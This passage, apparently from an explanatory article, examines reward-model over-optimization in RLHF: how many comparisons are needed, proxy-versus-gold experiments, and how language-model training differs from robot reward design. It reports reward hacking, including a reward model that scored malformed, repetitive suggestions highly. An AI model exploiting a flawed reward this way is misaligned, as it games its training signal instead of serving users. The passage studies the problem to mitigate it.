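where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The reasoning resembles picking the best of many random draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Responses that nobody has compared are, as far as the data show, only average. Moving K away from the reference can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, so a larger K stops helping once it exceeds roughly log M.

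More comparisons therefore bring diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. To double the useful KL divergence, developers would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They chose from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward they reached. When the gold model's answers were error-free, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation across different numbers of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. The pattern also held when the team added noise that changed about a third of the answers.

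The theory assumes that knowing the quality of one response doesn't help predict the quality of another, but real reward models generalise between similar responses. The close fit is therefore somewhat surprising, and it doesn't prove the theory's explanation. The experiments also used no human judges, and they selected or reweighted responses from an existing policy rather than training one. Both omissions matter to a developer who wants to use the formula to decide when to stop training.

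The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimization causes a similar decline in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. When there is a reward model, retraining it on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that suggests edits to pictures. Its reward model, trained on users' clicks, still gave high scores to malformed, long or repetitive suggestions, so the developers added rewards for valid output, familiar wording, suitable length and variety.

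### How far the comparison with robotics goes

The trade-offs between the two rewards also apply to language models, but a language model starts from a much better position than a robot. An untrained robot takes a long time to reach the door, whereas Qwen3-4B-Base solved 71.6% of the MATH500 problems before any reinforcement learning, so it could earn the verifiable reward often from the first step. Most of the prior knowledge that designers can put into a robot's hand-written reward is already in the language model's policy, and the KL penalty helps preserve it. The advantage disappears on problems the model never solves, where the verifiable reward is as sparse as the robot's 10 points for reaching the door.

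Language models can also practice quickly, without the manual resets that robots may need between attempts. Each of the one-stage runs by Yin and colleagues generated about 61,000 responses in around three hours on eight graphics processors.

Comparisons are also far more plentiful for language models. R1's 66,000 pairs exceed the largest number used for a single robot-arm task, and one reward model serves for many kinds of request. But developers have gathered this much data partly by having language models judge the pairs, and a reward model trained on those judgments also learns the judge's biases. Human comparisons are still useful. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that image models improved consistently as the reward model learned from more human comparisons.

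In language, the closest equivalent of the stopping-distance formula is the verifier, which applies an exact test for a correct answer or working code. It needs no human comparisons, but it can't measure whether an essay is interesting or an explanation is tactful. Guo and colleagues say that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, so for these they relied on examples prepared with human annotators and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.
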